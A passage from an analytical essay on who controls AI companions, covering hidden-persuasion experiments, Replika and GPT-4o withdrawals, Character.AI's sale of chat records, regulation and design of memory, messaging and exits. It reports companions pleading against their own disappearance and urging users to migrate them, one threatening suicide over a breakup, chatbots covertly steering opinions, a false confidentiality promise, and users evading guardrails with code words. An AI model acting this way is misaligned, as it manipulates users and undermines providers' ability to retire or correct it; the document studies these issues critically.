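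The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about the economy, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Those who did shifted their opinions by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because people rated their opinions immediately after it. The hidden instruction had a larger effect on people who had an opening for the argument in the day before the survey, but that effect was still less than a third of the open conversation's.

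Users rated the chatbot with hidden instructions as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it just as much. The instructions fail the test of endorsement because they depended on users not knowing about them, which makes them objectionable even though they mostly failed to steer anyone. The open conversation worked even though people recognised it as an attempt to persuade them, so the secret influence was not the stronger one here.

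This is reassuring, but only about one kind of manipulation, on one issue, with deliberately restrained instructions. In a less reassuring side experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to others, and paid everyone to discuss the subject with it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slant on a subject seems to matter more when the conversation is already about that subject.

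People mostly talk to a companion about their own lives, so a slanted one would have a chance to influence them almost every evening. A man thinking of lending his brother money would raise the subject himself, and the companion would not need to introduce a topic like universal basic income. Cheng and colleagues found that people saw a quarrel differently after one conversation with an agreeable chatbot than after one with a critical chatbot. None of these experiments tested the effect of eight weeks of such conversations.

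## Who holds the control that users lack?

The researchers who hid arguments about basic income in a chatbot could do so because they ran it. Any company that runs a companion has the same control. The woman whose mother is ill can set up her daily check-in exactly as she wants it, but her settings work only as long as the company keeps the feature, the model that writes the messages and the app itself. If the company replaces the model overnight, her settings will stay the same and the next message will still arrive in the hours she chose, but it may read as though a stranger had written it.

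### Replika in 2023

In early February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, without warning the paying subscribers who had been able to use the feature. On 2 February Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The change affected users everywhere, and it is unclear how far the order prompted it. In late March, after weeks of protest, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

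Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarises a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues in which users treated the removal as equivalent to their companion's death and expressed grief and betrayal. Ciriello and colleagues describe the dispute partly as a conflict between users' autonomy and the provider's control.

Grief was an understandable response to losing one feature. A companion that had flirted with someone for a year now changed the subject when he flirted back, and he had no way of knowing that only one feature had gone. He still had the name, avatar and relationship type he had chosen. But he could control only what Luka had put in a menu, which did not include the companion's manner towards him.

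Luka could fairly say that nobody has a right to sexual conversation from a particular app, and that a company may have good reasons to stop providing it, especially if children use the app. This defends the decision to stop but doesn't justify giving users no warning.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Protests followed under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying users.

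People who got GPT-4o back still did not fully control which model answered them. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A woman could select GPT-4o, start talking about her mother's operation, and get an answer from GPT-5. There may have been good safety reasons for this, but it affected the conversations for which many people had wanted the old model.

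On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand because people on the free plan could not choose the model, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is many people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after individuals lost it.

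Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the August campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some writers were mourning, but others objected mainly to having had no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not reliably more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half also spoke of rights. Part of this link is a matter of vocabulary, since someone who complains of being forced is already close to talking about rights. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts. Still, the complaint about lost choice seems separate from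 the grief and betrayal, and a kinder farewell from the company would have addressed only the latter.

Wu followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, but this time OpenAI did not bring the model back. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for the company to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects, and 42% called for GPT-4o to be kept or restored. About 20% called for users to have more power to choose a model or refuse a switch, and only 1% called for compensation or another remedy for users' losses.

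These percentages are rough. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only its sorting of people's reasons, not their demands, against the judgments of other models and a human coder. The accounts posted about ten times each on average, so the figures describe committed campaigners. But even they asked for an explanation at least as often as they asked for the model.

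The campaign succeeded in August and failed in February, although it was larger the second time. Both times, users could only complain or cancel their subscriptions.

### How users work around the company

Some users tried to keep their companions without the company's help. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about romantic AI companions, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. None of the interviewees had set out to find a romantic partner, and several had begun by asking for help with job applications or writing.

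Lee and colleagues use "steering" to mean what people do on a platform to create a companion, maintain it, and recover it after an update. The simplest method is to write instructions for how the companion should behave. Many participants also repeated "anchor words" (phrases or shared jokes) that they believed would bring back the companion's familiar manner. One replaced "love" with "glow" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's guardrails, the limits a company builds in to prevent certain replies. Two added a statement that they knew the relationship was a simulation.

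Participants also kept long records of their relationships, sometimes outside the chatbot in services such as Google Docs. When an update changed a companion too much, some copied their records and instructions into Claude, Grok, Gemini or another system. One woman said her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though a little less poetically. A man who also moved his companion accepted that it would be "a little bit different".

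Moving a companion to another system makes sense only to users who think it can exist apart from the original one. In one post Lai analysed, a user insisted of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai cites an earlier study by Jaime Banks that found the same difference among users when Soulmate, a companion app, closed. Those who saw their companion as an idea or a set of data could try to recreate it elsewhere, while those who identified it with the app could only grieve. A right to export chats would therefore matter a lot to some users and hardly at all to others.

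These methods differ in how much control they give users. An anchor word works only while the model responds to it, and the company can change that response without knowing that anyone relied on the word. The company cannot change a record kept on the user's own computer, but the record is useless without a model to read it. One participant moved her companion to a model that ran locally. This comes closest to removing the provider, but it requires technical skill and usually means accepting a weaker model.

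The survey's respondents said they had the most influence over their relationships, followed by the companion and then the company, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. With 43 respondents, the survey shows little about users in general, and it measures only their sense of control. Still, it is striking that people in a romance rated a software company's influence about as high as their partner's. The language on the Reddit forum had been growing slightly more positive, but after GPT-5 came out it began to grow slightly more negative. Members posted fewer creative prompts and pictures, and more about platform updates.

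One participant hesitated to control her companion and encouraged him to define himself. One respondent was pleased that, with the new model, her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

Lee and colleagues question whether guardrails that restrict companionship are the best way to protect people, because their participants found ways around them. Their doubt is reasonable for these participants, who belonged to communities that share such methods. People who simply closed the app when they met a guardrail would have had little reason to join. The guardrails may therefore work better on casual users than on attached users, who presumably worry the companies most.

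### When attachment protects a model

Users' loyalty can be a problem for a company that has good reason to withdraw a model. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to Wu, OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Yet after the August protests it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon, in an X post that later disappeared. This was one employee's opinion, and OpenAI said it kept the model because of users' needs and preferences.

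*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model good at responding to emotions can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, users' attachment is itself a safety concern. This can happen without the model wanting anything, because companies train models partly on users' approval, users become attached to the models they like best, and attached users campaign to keep them. Users would be especially loyal in defending a model that pleased them at the expense of their judgement.

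Some of the companions that Lee and colleagues describe took a more direct part in their own preservation. Participants reported that companions had expressed a fear of disappearing, asked them to make memory documents, or encouraged them to move to another platform. One expressed panic. A language model that has spent months writing as a romantic partner may well produce such messages when the relationship seems about to end, and the messages are not evidence that it feels fear. But Lee and colleagues think the messages probably motivated people to act, much as a chatbot's plea can keep someone from ending a conversation.

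This danger is easy to overstate, because attachment to GPT-4o delayed OpenAI's decision to retire it but did not prevent it. The protesters may also have known something the company did not, since people who had used the model every day for a year were well placed to say what it had done for them. A company that calls an old model flawed may also want to stop paying to run it.

Even so, the episode shows why providers should have some control that users lack. If every user could keep every model indefinitely, nobody could recall a dangerous one. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes should be able to recall the car even from an owner who loves it. But a recall notice normally explains the fault, which suggests what was missing from GPT-4o's withdrawal. Users who are given a reason can accept or dispute it, and the campaigners most often demanded an explanation of this kind.

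### Character.AI's chats

A bankruptcy can transfer a provider's control to someone the users never dealt with. Character.AI, where people create characters and talk to them, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell substantially all its assets free of other parties' claims. Those assets included its users' conversations. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), there were more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

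Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI users' chat records. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The sale would also include users' internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to some of them. The company had written in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

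*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A model that imitates therapists is likely to say this even if nobody at the company wrote it, because real therapists say similar things. A real therapist has a professional duty to keep such a promise. The character only appeared to have one, and whether users' messages stayed private depended on whoever owned the servers.

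The first contract for the platform valued it at $10 million. The buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it as its preferred bidder. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale depended on the court letting the chats change hands "without requiring any further consent" and freeing the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the service. Character.AI's promises in the contract about consent and privacy expired when the sale closed. The attorneys general said that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

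Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that accounts of under-18s will not be transferred. A child who registered with a false birth date may still count as an adult. The announcement also says the buyer is committed to high standards of privacy, but this is not a term that users could enforce. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

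The company has a point about continuity. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may want her chats transferred to the buyer, because without them she would lose much of the character, as Replika's and GPT-4o's users did, while someone who told a therapist character about an eating disorder may want the records destroyed. Asking each user would satisfy both, but the contract was written to avoid that. American bankruptcy law lets a court approve a sale of personal information that conflicts with the seller's privacy policy, after an ombudsman has had the chance to advise the court. The company, the buyer and a judge therefore decide what happens to the chats.

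### People who never chose the system

Users' chats also contain information about other people. If the woman's app changed owners, the new owner would also get her mother's diagnosis, even though her mother has never opened an account.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Futuring Social Assemblages*, distinguish the primary users of a social AI system from its "non-primary users". A primary user owns or operates the system and can control it, while a non-primary user has less control and less access, and often does not know the system is there. Their example is someone who receives an e-mail reply without knowing that an AI wrote it.

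Suppose the woman has her app write a message to her brother every evening about their mother. She approves each one, and they are kinder and clearer than she could manage after a day at the hospital. One night her brother replies that he is frightened and has started drinking again. The app stores his reply and uses it to draft the next message, though he thought he was confiding only in his sister. She can see, correct and delete what the app holds about him, but he can't. The better the app imitates her, the less likely he is to ask whether she is using one.

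Designers who try to increase user control usually have the sister in mind. She has all the controls in the check-in. Giving her more would not help her brother, and some might make his position worse. For example, a setting that makes the messages sound more like her would increase her control over the app but make him less likely to notice that she is using it.

Wang and colleagues explored such situations with 24 graduate students in an online computer science programme. Twelve took part in workshops about how AI might support their social lives. The researchers then discussed 15 fictional storyboards they had created with 18 participants, six of whom had attended the workshops. Participants worried about the privacy and consent of the people with whom AI users would interact. They also feared that AI would weaken the connections it was supposed to support and leave its users less able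 to act for themselves socially. The storyboards showed imagined technology and the participants knew more about AI than most people, so the study identifies plausible harms but doesn't show how common they are.

People have long sent words that somebody else wrote, such as the verse in a birthday card or a letter drafted by a secretary. But the recipient of a card can tell that the sender did not write the verse, and the card does not keep a copy of the reply. A simple remedy would be for the woman to tell her brother about the app, but this relies on her good manners, because he has no setting that could make her do it.

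### What the law requires

Four sets of rules that deal directly with social machines are in force in December 2026. They mostly impose duties on companies.

| Rule | Applies since | Who gains power | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Mostly the state, through duties on companies | State attorney general |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | 1 January 2026 | Users, but only to sue over an injury | Injured users, in court |
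| China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI | 15 July 2026 | The state above all, and users to some extent | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Users gain information but little power | National authorities |

New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. This definition is based on memory and initiative, two parts of a conversation over which users tend to have little control, but the law gives users no new control over either. The company must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. It must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The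 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Companies must maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Their additional duties to users they know to be minors include reminding them at least every three hours to take a break and taking measures to prevent sexually explicit images. It is uncertain how well such reminders work.

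Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for a court order to stop it and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This right may make companies more careful, but people can sue only after they have been harmed, and only over the duties in the law. A man whose AI companion became cold and forgetful after an update could not use the law to restore the earlier version.

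Article 50 of the EU AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It probably is obvious to someone who has downloaded Replika and chosen its appearance, so the rule adds little to her control. It matters more to people who have not chosen the system. If the woman's app answered her brother by itself, he would be dealing directly with an AI, so its provider would have to design it to tell him. If she approves and sends each message herself, this duty does not seem to apply. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, but this helps her brother only if his software detects the mark and shows it to him.

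Europeans have more control under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right to a copy of their personal data and, in many circumstances, a right to have it deleted. The right to a copy is partly meant to make possible what the participants did informally when they copied their companions' records by hand. But these rights cover only records, so a user could take away a copy of her chats with GPT-4o but could not require OpenAI to keep the model.

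China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. They do more than the other three rules to protect users' power to end a conversation. Companies must provide an easy way to leave and must not obstruct users who try to do so. Many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would probably break this rule. Companies must also remind users after two hours of continuous use and let them delete their conversations.

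The same measures give the Chinese state a great deal of control over AI companions. Companies must keep out content that the authorities consider harmful to national security or public order. Large services must submit safety assessments to regulators, who can order changes or suspend a service. A user in China can leave her companion more easily than a user in New York can, but she has no more power to keep it. The government also has an additional way to take it away.

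None of the four rules gives users a right to keep a model, feature or personality they have come to rely on. The draft of the Chinese measures, published in December 2025, at least included a requirement that companies handle the withdrawal of a feature properly, for example by giving notice. Luka gave no notice in 2023. The two weeks' notice that OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-4o would presumably have met the requirement.

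## Designs meant to keep both

Current laws require companies to provide an exit or a reminder, but leave most of an AI companion's design to its maker. Designers have proposed ways to give users more control without making the companionship worse. Most proposals each address one part of control, and researchers have tested few of them on people who use companions.

### Who speaks first

*Automation*, a chapter in a 2025 textbook by Kasper Hornbæk, Per Ola Kristensson and Antti Oulasvirta, traces shared initiative to a debate published in 1997. Shneiderman defended interfaces that people operate directly, while Pattie Maes argued for software agents that learn a person's habits and offer help unprompted. They came to agree that users should be able to manipulate the agents directly. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles for systems in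 which either the person or the program may take the next step.

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read each e-mail its user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. If p was low it did nothing, if p was high it drafted an appointment, and in between it asked. The right cut-off depends on what a mistake costs. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and C the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives

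p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a welcome message from a companion is worth 0.3 to its user. At 7 p.m. an unwelcome message harms her by 0.1, so the companion should write if the chance that she wants to hear from it is above 25%. At 11 p.m. an unwelcome message may wake her, so the harm is 0.6 and the chance must be above 67%.

The calculation protects the user only if B and C are the benefits and costs to her, as Horvitz intended. If a company instead set B to the value of a returning customer, its companion would write to her far more often.

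LookOut could also appear as an animated character. If the user said "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the user ignored it, it made an apologetic gesture and left. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a "courteous butler". Leaving in this way did not make it seem less social, since knowing when to leave is part of a butler's social skill.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises research suggesting that proactive assistants can better preserve their users' agency by asking, confirming or explaining before they act. Asking works less well for a companion, because a message at 11 p.m. asking whether it may write is already an interruption. The companion needs permission earlier. In *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026), participants registered their usual wake-up times and bedtimes before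 a chatbot began sending them several messages a day. *Proactive AI* (2026) holds that contact must respect the user's authorisation, quiet hours and limits on frequency, and that a policy outside the system should set these. It would also let people inspect pending messages, the reasons for them and decisions not to send one.

How firmly a system keeps such limits depends on whether its program code or its language model makes the final decision. Feng and colleagues found both arrangements in the open-source systems they inspected. The assistant Sentient holds back notifications during quiet hours regardless of its model's output. The assistant GAIA merely instructs its model not to repeat an offer that the user has declined. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, whatever the model writes goes to the user's phone unless it outputs an explicit marker to stay silent. Users cannot tell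 these arrangements apart by talking to the system.

*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) offers some evidence that asking permission need not make a machine seem less alive. It compared versions of a robot coach that might share what someone had told it. Among the versions that took the initiative, participants rated the one with user control and clear information as slightly more lifelike than the one with neither (3.89 against 3.60). The gap is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and users controlled what the robot shared, not when it spoke. Of 200 participants, 99 wanted the robot to request permission only beforehand, in private, 100 wanted it to ask both beforehand and at the time, and one wanted it to ask only at the time.

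Large companies have begun to release proactive features too. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which researches subjects from a user's chats overnight and presents the results in the morning. The same year, Meta confirmed that it was testing follow-up messages from chatbots made in its AI Studio. A bot could write within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, but only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the bot would stop. These rules limit unwanted messages, but Meta chose the limits.

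### Broad settings and particular corrections

GPT-5 came with four optional personalities for ChatGPT, including a cynic and a listener. By the end of 2025, users could also adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. These settings are broad because they set the model's general manner but not its exact sentences. The results of the robot butler experiment favour broad settings like these over detailed programming.

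Broad settings don't help much when someone wants to change one particular thing. The textbook *Automation* describes a model of shared control based on riding a horse. On a familiar route, the rider keeps a loose rein and indicates only the destination. When the horse goes wrong, the rider tightens the rein and guides it more closely. The textbook recommends offering both levels of control when a person and a machine have different abilities.

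For a companion, the loose rein might be a setting such as "gentle", and the tight rein an instruction such as "call him my partner", which the app would store and enforce. Day had no tight rein, and it kept saying "boyfriend". A stored correction would have fixed that, but it would also have removed some of the stubbornness that made Day seem to have a will, though few people would miss stubbornness of that kind.

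Yun and colleagues suggest letting users switch between a "listening mode", in which the chatbot follows, and a "coaching mode", in which it guides. Offering this choice between conversations might be least intrusive. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) asked people about system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's replies. Of those who wanted to influence them, 46.5% wanted to do so in the settings, 38.4% at first use and 36% at the start of a new session. One participant wanted only presets, to avoid complications and safety risks.

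Letting users control a chatbot's personality may also make them too trusting. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants trusted automation more after using a chatbot whose personality they could adjust than they had before. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the personality settings, and the study attributes part of the increase to the chatbot's human-like qualities. It recommends making the system's "bot-ness" explicit to guard against misplaced trust.

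### What a companion may keep, use and mention

A single switch for memory covers three permissions that Guo, He and Quan (2026) distinguish in *Before Bringing It Up*: permission to keep a piece of information, to use it in a particular situation and to mention it. They interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. Two users described companions that remembered correctly. One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink, and the companion reminded her not to have anything cold.

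One interviewee wanted the system to ask before each use of a memory, while others cared more about inspecting, correcting and deleting what the system kept. Frequent requests for confirmation would damage the conversation, and even announcing a memory can spoil its effect. One interviewee liked it when a role-play character put the user's hand in his own pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. The gesture conveyed a shared past because the character did not explain it.

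This is a conflict because a user who sees only the gesture cannot tell which stored record produced it. Letting her open a list of the memories behind each reply later would reduce the conflict without interrupting the scene.

Guo and colleagues turned their findings into instructions for a language model. Before using a memory, the model is meant to check whether it is still valid, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, whether the present moment justifies using it, and how much of it to use. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. In 400 comparisons across five models, two AI judges preferred the replies written with this procedure, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but the advantage was uncertain for the GPT and Claude models. No users judged the replies, and a model may fail to follow the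 instructions.

Users who view and edit records also need to see where each one came from. GAIA counts only what the user has said as evidence about the user, whereas Miru, a companion app, also stores its model's impressions. A useful memory screen would separate statements ("you said you were tired") from impressions ("seems to avoid difficult subjects"). Users need to know what deletion does, too. Feng and colleagues found that Leon, an assistant, marks records as deleted but removes them permanently only after a retention period. Another system, Ombre Brain, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, and moves faded ones to an archive. These rules may preserve the memory a user most wants to lose, even if the fading feels natural.

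Users do not always want to see everything their companions write. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues connected her companion to e-mail so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another seldom interfered with her companion's diaries, but had it delete and revise a public forum post that disclosed her occupation. Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility", under which users can always inspect and correct records about themselves and actions that affect the outside world, while the companion's own writings may stay unread. This preserves much of the appearance of a private life. The boundary is blurry, though, because a companion's diary is likely to contain many guesses about its user.

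### Goals on demand

Yun and colleagues' translucent design would let users look up the purposes behind a conversation. A user might tap a message to open a panel showing the chatbot's current strategy and the memories it is using, then change how much the chatbot leads the conversation or override a limit. The panel would show only what affects the next exchange.

One woman who had felt dragged along at Day's pace said that knowing its plan would have helped her organise the conversation. A panel that showed the plan on demand would suit both her and those who preferred not to know. Yun and colleagues did not test one, and its obvious weakness is that a user who doesn't suspect a chatbot is steering her has no reason to open it.

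The closest experiment is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group learned the chatbot's purpose without having to ask, because they first read its actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal its aim. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 in a group that received no disclosure. The group that read the instructions also rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about 5 points colder than did those who saw only an AI label.

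That is a modest social loss in exchange for halving the effect of a hidden purpose. The loss may be smaller for a well-meaning companion, such as one whose stated goal was "find out whether she wants to talk about the hospital", because these participants had learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide something.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, doubt that transparency can provide control. They argue that explaining everything while an automated system is working would overload people, and fear that the result would be "pseudo-accountability". Translucent design reduces the overload by showing less, but it could still lead to pseudo-accountability if a company showed a user its chatbot's goal and then held her responsible for whatever followed. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also object to direct manipulation of machines that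 people experience as counterparts, because nobody operates a colleague that way. They expect people to negotiate with such machines instead. Negotiation suits a conversation well enough, but a request such as "please don't write at night" gives the user control only if something enforces it.

### Reminders that it is an AI

Some laws require chatbots to repeat that they are not human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on another of their groups, showing a card before the conversation and a banner throughout. The chatbot moved their opinions by 13.1 points, practically the same as without a label, and the label made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed. Almost everyone noticed the label. But 98 to 99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had been talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from it.

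Labels can matter when they change what people believe. In experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, the AI had no advantage over human partners in creating closeness when it was labeled as AI. This suggests that disclosure makes people feel less close to an AI they would otherwise have taken for a person. It doesn't show that reminding Replika users of what they already know would have the same effect.

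Reminders might also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, so a reminder could lead them to confide more and become more attached. It could also emphasise to isolated people that their only source of support is not a person. In the most extreme case, they fear it could prompt thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in their last message before dying.

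These concerns do not rest on measured effects, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when reminders should appear and when they should pause. On present evidence, a reminder does little to protect people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Telling them the chatbot's goal looks more useful. The field still lacks an experiment that assigns different reminders to lonely people who use companion chatbots and follows them for months.

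### Leaving without a scene

The simplest design for letting users leave is a neutral goodbye. When the user says she is going, the companion says goodbye, asks nothing and stays silent for a while. N.E.K.O, an open-source companion, enforces the silence in its code. In the experiments on farewells, people left soonest after a plain goodbye.

Commercial companions often behave differently. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. Companions coaxed users to continue and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A neutral goodbye is somewhat less realistic, because a human partner might well protest at a break-up, but the loss seems small, and a user who wants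 a dramatic parting could ask for one.

Break reminders interrupt people who have not decided to leave. ChatGPT has shown them in long sessions since August 2025. Chen and Gero (2026) review earlier work on other technologies in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. In that work, goal reminders, time limits and similar obstacles reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. When Chen and Gero designed obstacles for chatbots, they rejected long lockouts as likely to feel punitive in a conversation. Their experiment had 24 people do short writing tasks, so it cannot show how a reminder would affect someone confiding in an AI companion. A sensible reminder would let users choose the interval in advance and would appear only at a pause in the conversation.

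Export is for people who want to leave a company but keep their companion. A useful file would contain the chats, the personality instructions and the stored memories, with guesses marked as guesses, in a format another system could read. Offering export doesn't make the companion seem less social while the relationship continues. Whether the companion seems the same after the move depends on the new model, as people who moved theirs after GPT-5 came out discovered.

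### A message at 11 p.m.

Suppose the woman whose mother is ill has been using a new companion for a month. On Thursday she visits the hospital, gets no bad news, comes home tired and goes to bed early. At 11 p.m., while she is asleep, the companion sends her the message "You've been quiet since the hospital. Is it bad news?"

In the weak design, a timer wakes the model after six hours without a message from the user. Its instructions describe a long silence as something that may signal coldness and tell it to avoid disturbing her at night, but the code doesn't prevent it from doing so. When she types "not now", the model adds to its record of the relationship that she withdraws when she is worried, and it will read that record before writing to her again. Feng and colleagues found versions of most of these mechanisms in real systems.

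In the strong design, the app asked for her bedtime when she signed up. She chose midnight and allowed one message an evening, so the companion followed her rules even though it woke her. The designs differ in what she can do next.

| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| See | The message only | On request, what triggered it, its goal and the memories it used |
| Change | The companion's name and manner | The hours, frequency and permitted subjects of messages |
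| Undo | Delete the message from her screen | Delete the guess about her silence, and see when it will be erased from storage |
| Forbid | All notifications from the app | Any message prompted by silence, with a rule that the model cannot override |

When she presses the message, the app shows "No message from you for six hours. You said on Monday that you would visit the hospital today." She moves her bedtime to ten and blocks messages prompted by silence. Under the weak design, she could stop these messages only by turning off all notifications, including a reminder about visiting hours that she wants.

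Her "not now" is ambiguous, since she may mean tonight or every night. Leon has a model decide whether a reply counts as a refusal, and the model can misjudge an answer like "maybe later". The strong design treats "not now" as a refusal for tonight and asks her the next time she opens the app whether to make the rule permanent.

Strict quiet hours would also block messages on nights when she may be lying awake and glad to hear from someone. LookOut had a setting in which it took no action but showed a small red tick when it would have acted. A companion could similarly leave a late message inside the app, with no sound or notification, for her to find if she opens it.

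The explanation makes the message seem less like a sign of concern, because it reveals a six-hour timer. Showing it only on request limits this harm. The model still determines whether to write within the hours she allows and what to write, so changing the rules doesn't let her dictate the next message. Neither design can restore the sleep she lost.

### Whether anyone will use the settings

Designs like this take a lot of effort for a tired person to use. Feng and colleagues cite research showing that smart speaker owners made little use of mute buttons and recording histories. Auditing a companion's memory takes more effort than pressing a mute button, so few people are likely to do it.

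One option is to put controls where problems occur. Some of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed restricted their companions only after something had gone wrong, so people are more likely to use a control attached to an unwelcome message than one in a settings menu. Researchers have also experimented with smart speakers that listen only when a person looks at them or speaks louder, which makes control part of ordinary interaction. Some people do use settings, including a daily companion user interviewed by Guo and colleagues who had disabled its proactive messages.

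Defaults matter more because they protect people who never change their settings. Feng and colleagues recommend that systems send nothing unless the model affirmatively decides to, and that they store refusals as rules rather than as instructions to the model.

The harder part of the objection is that, as Chen and Hiniker point out, companion apps profit when users invest in the relationship, so a firm has little reason to make silence the default. They give examples of regulators changing such incentives in the dating industry. After the US Federal Trade Commission challenged deceptive "someone likes you" notifications, a permanent order required Match Group to make its disclosures clearer and cancellation simpler. The dating app Bumble responded to a British law by automatically blurring nude images and letting the recipient decide whether to look. Bumble's design is a good model for companions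 because it protects people by default and leaves the choice with them.

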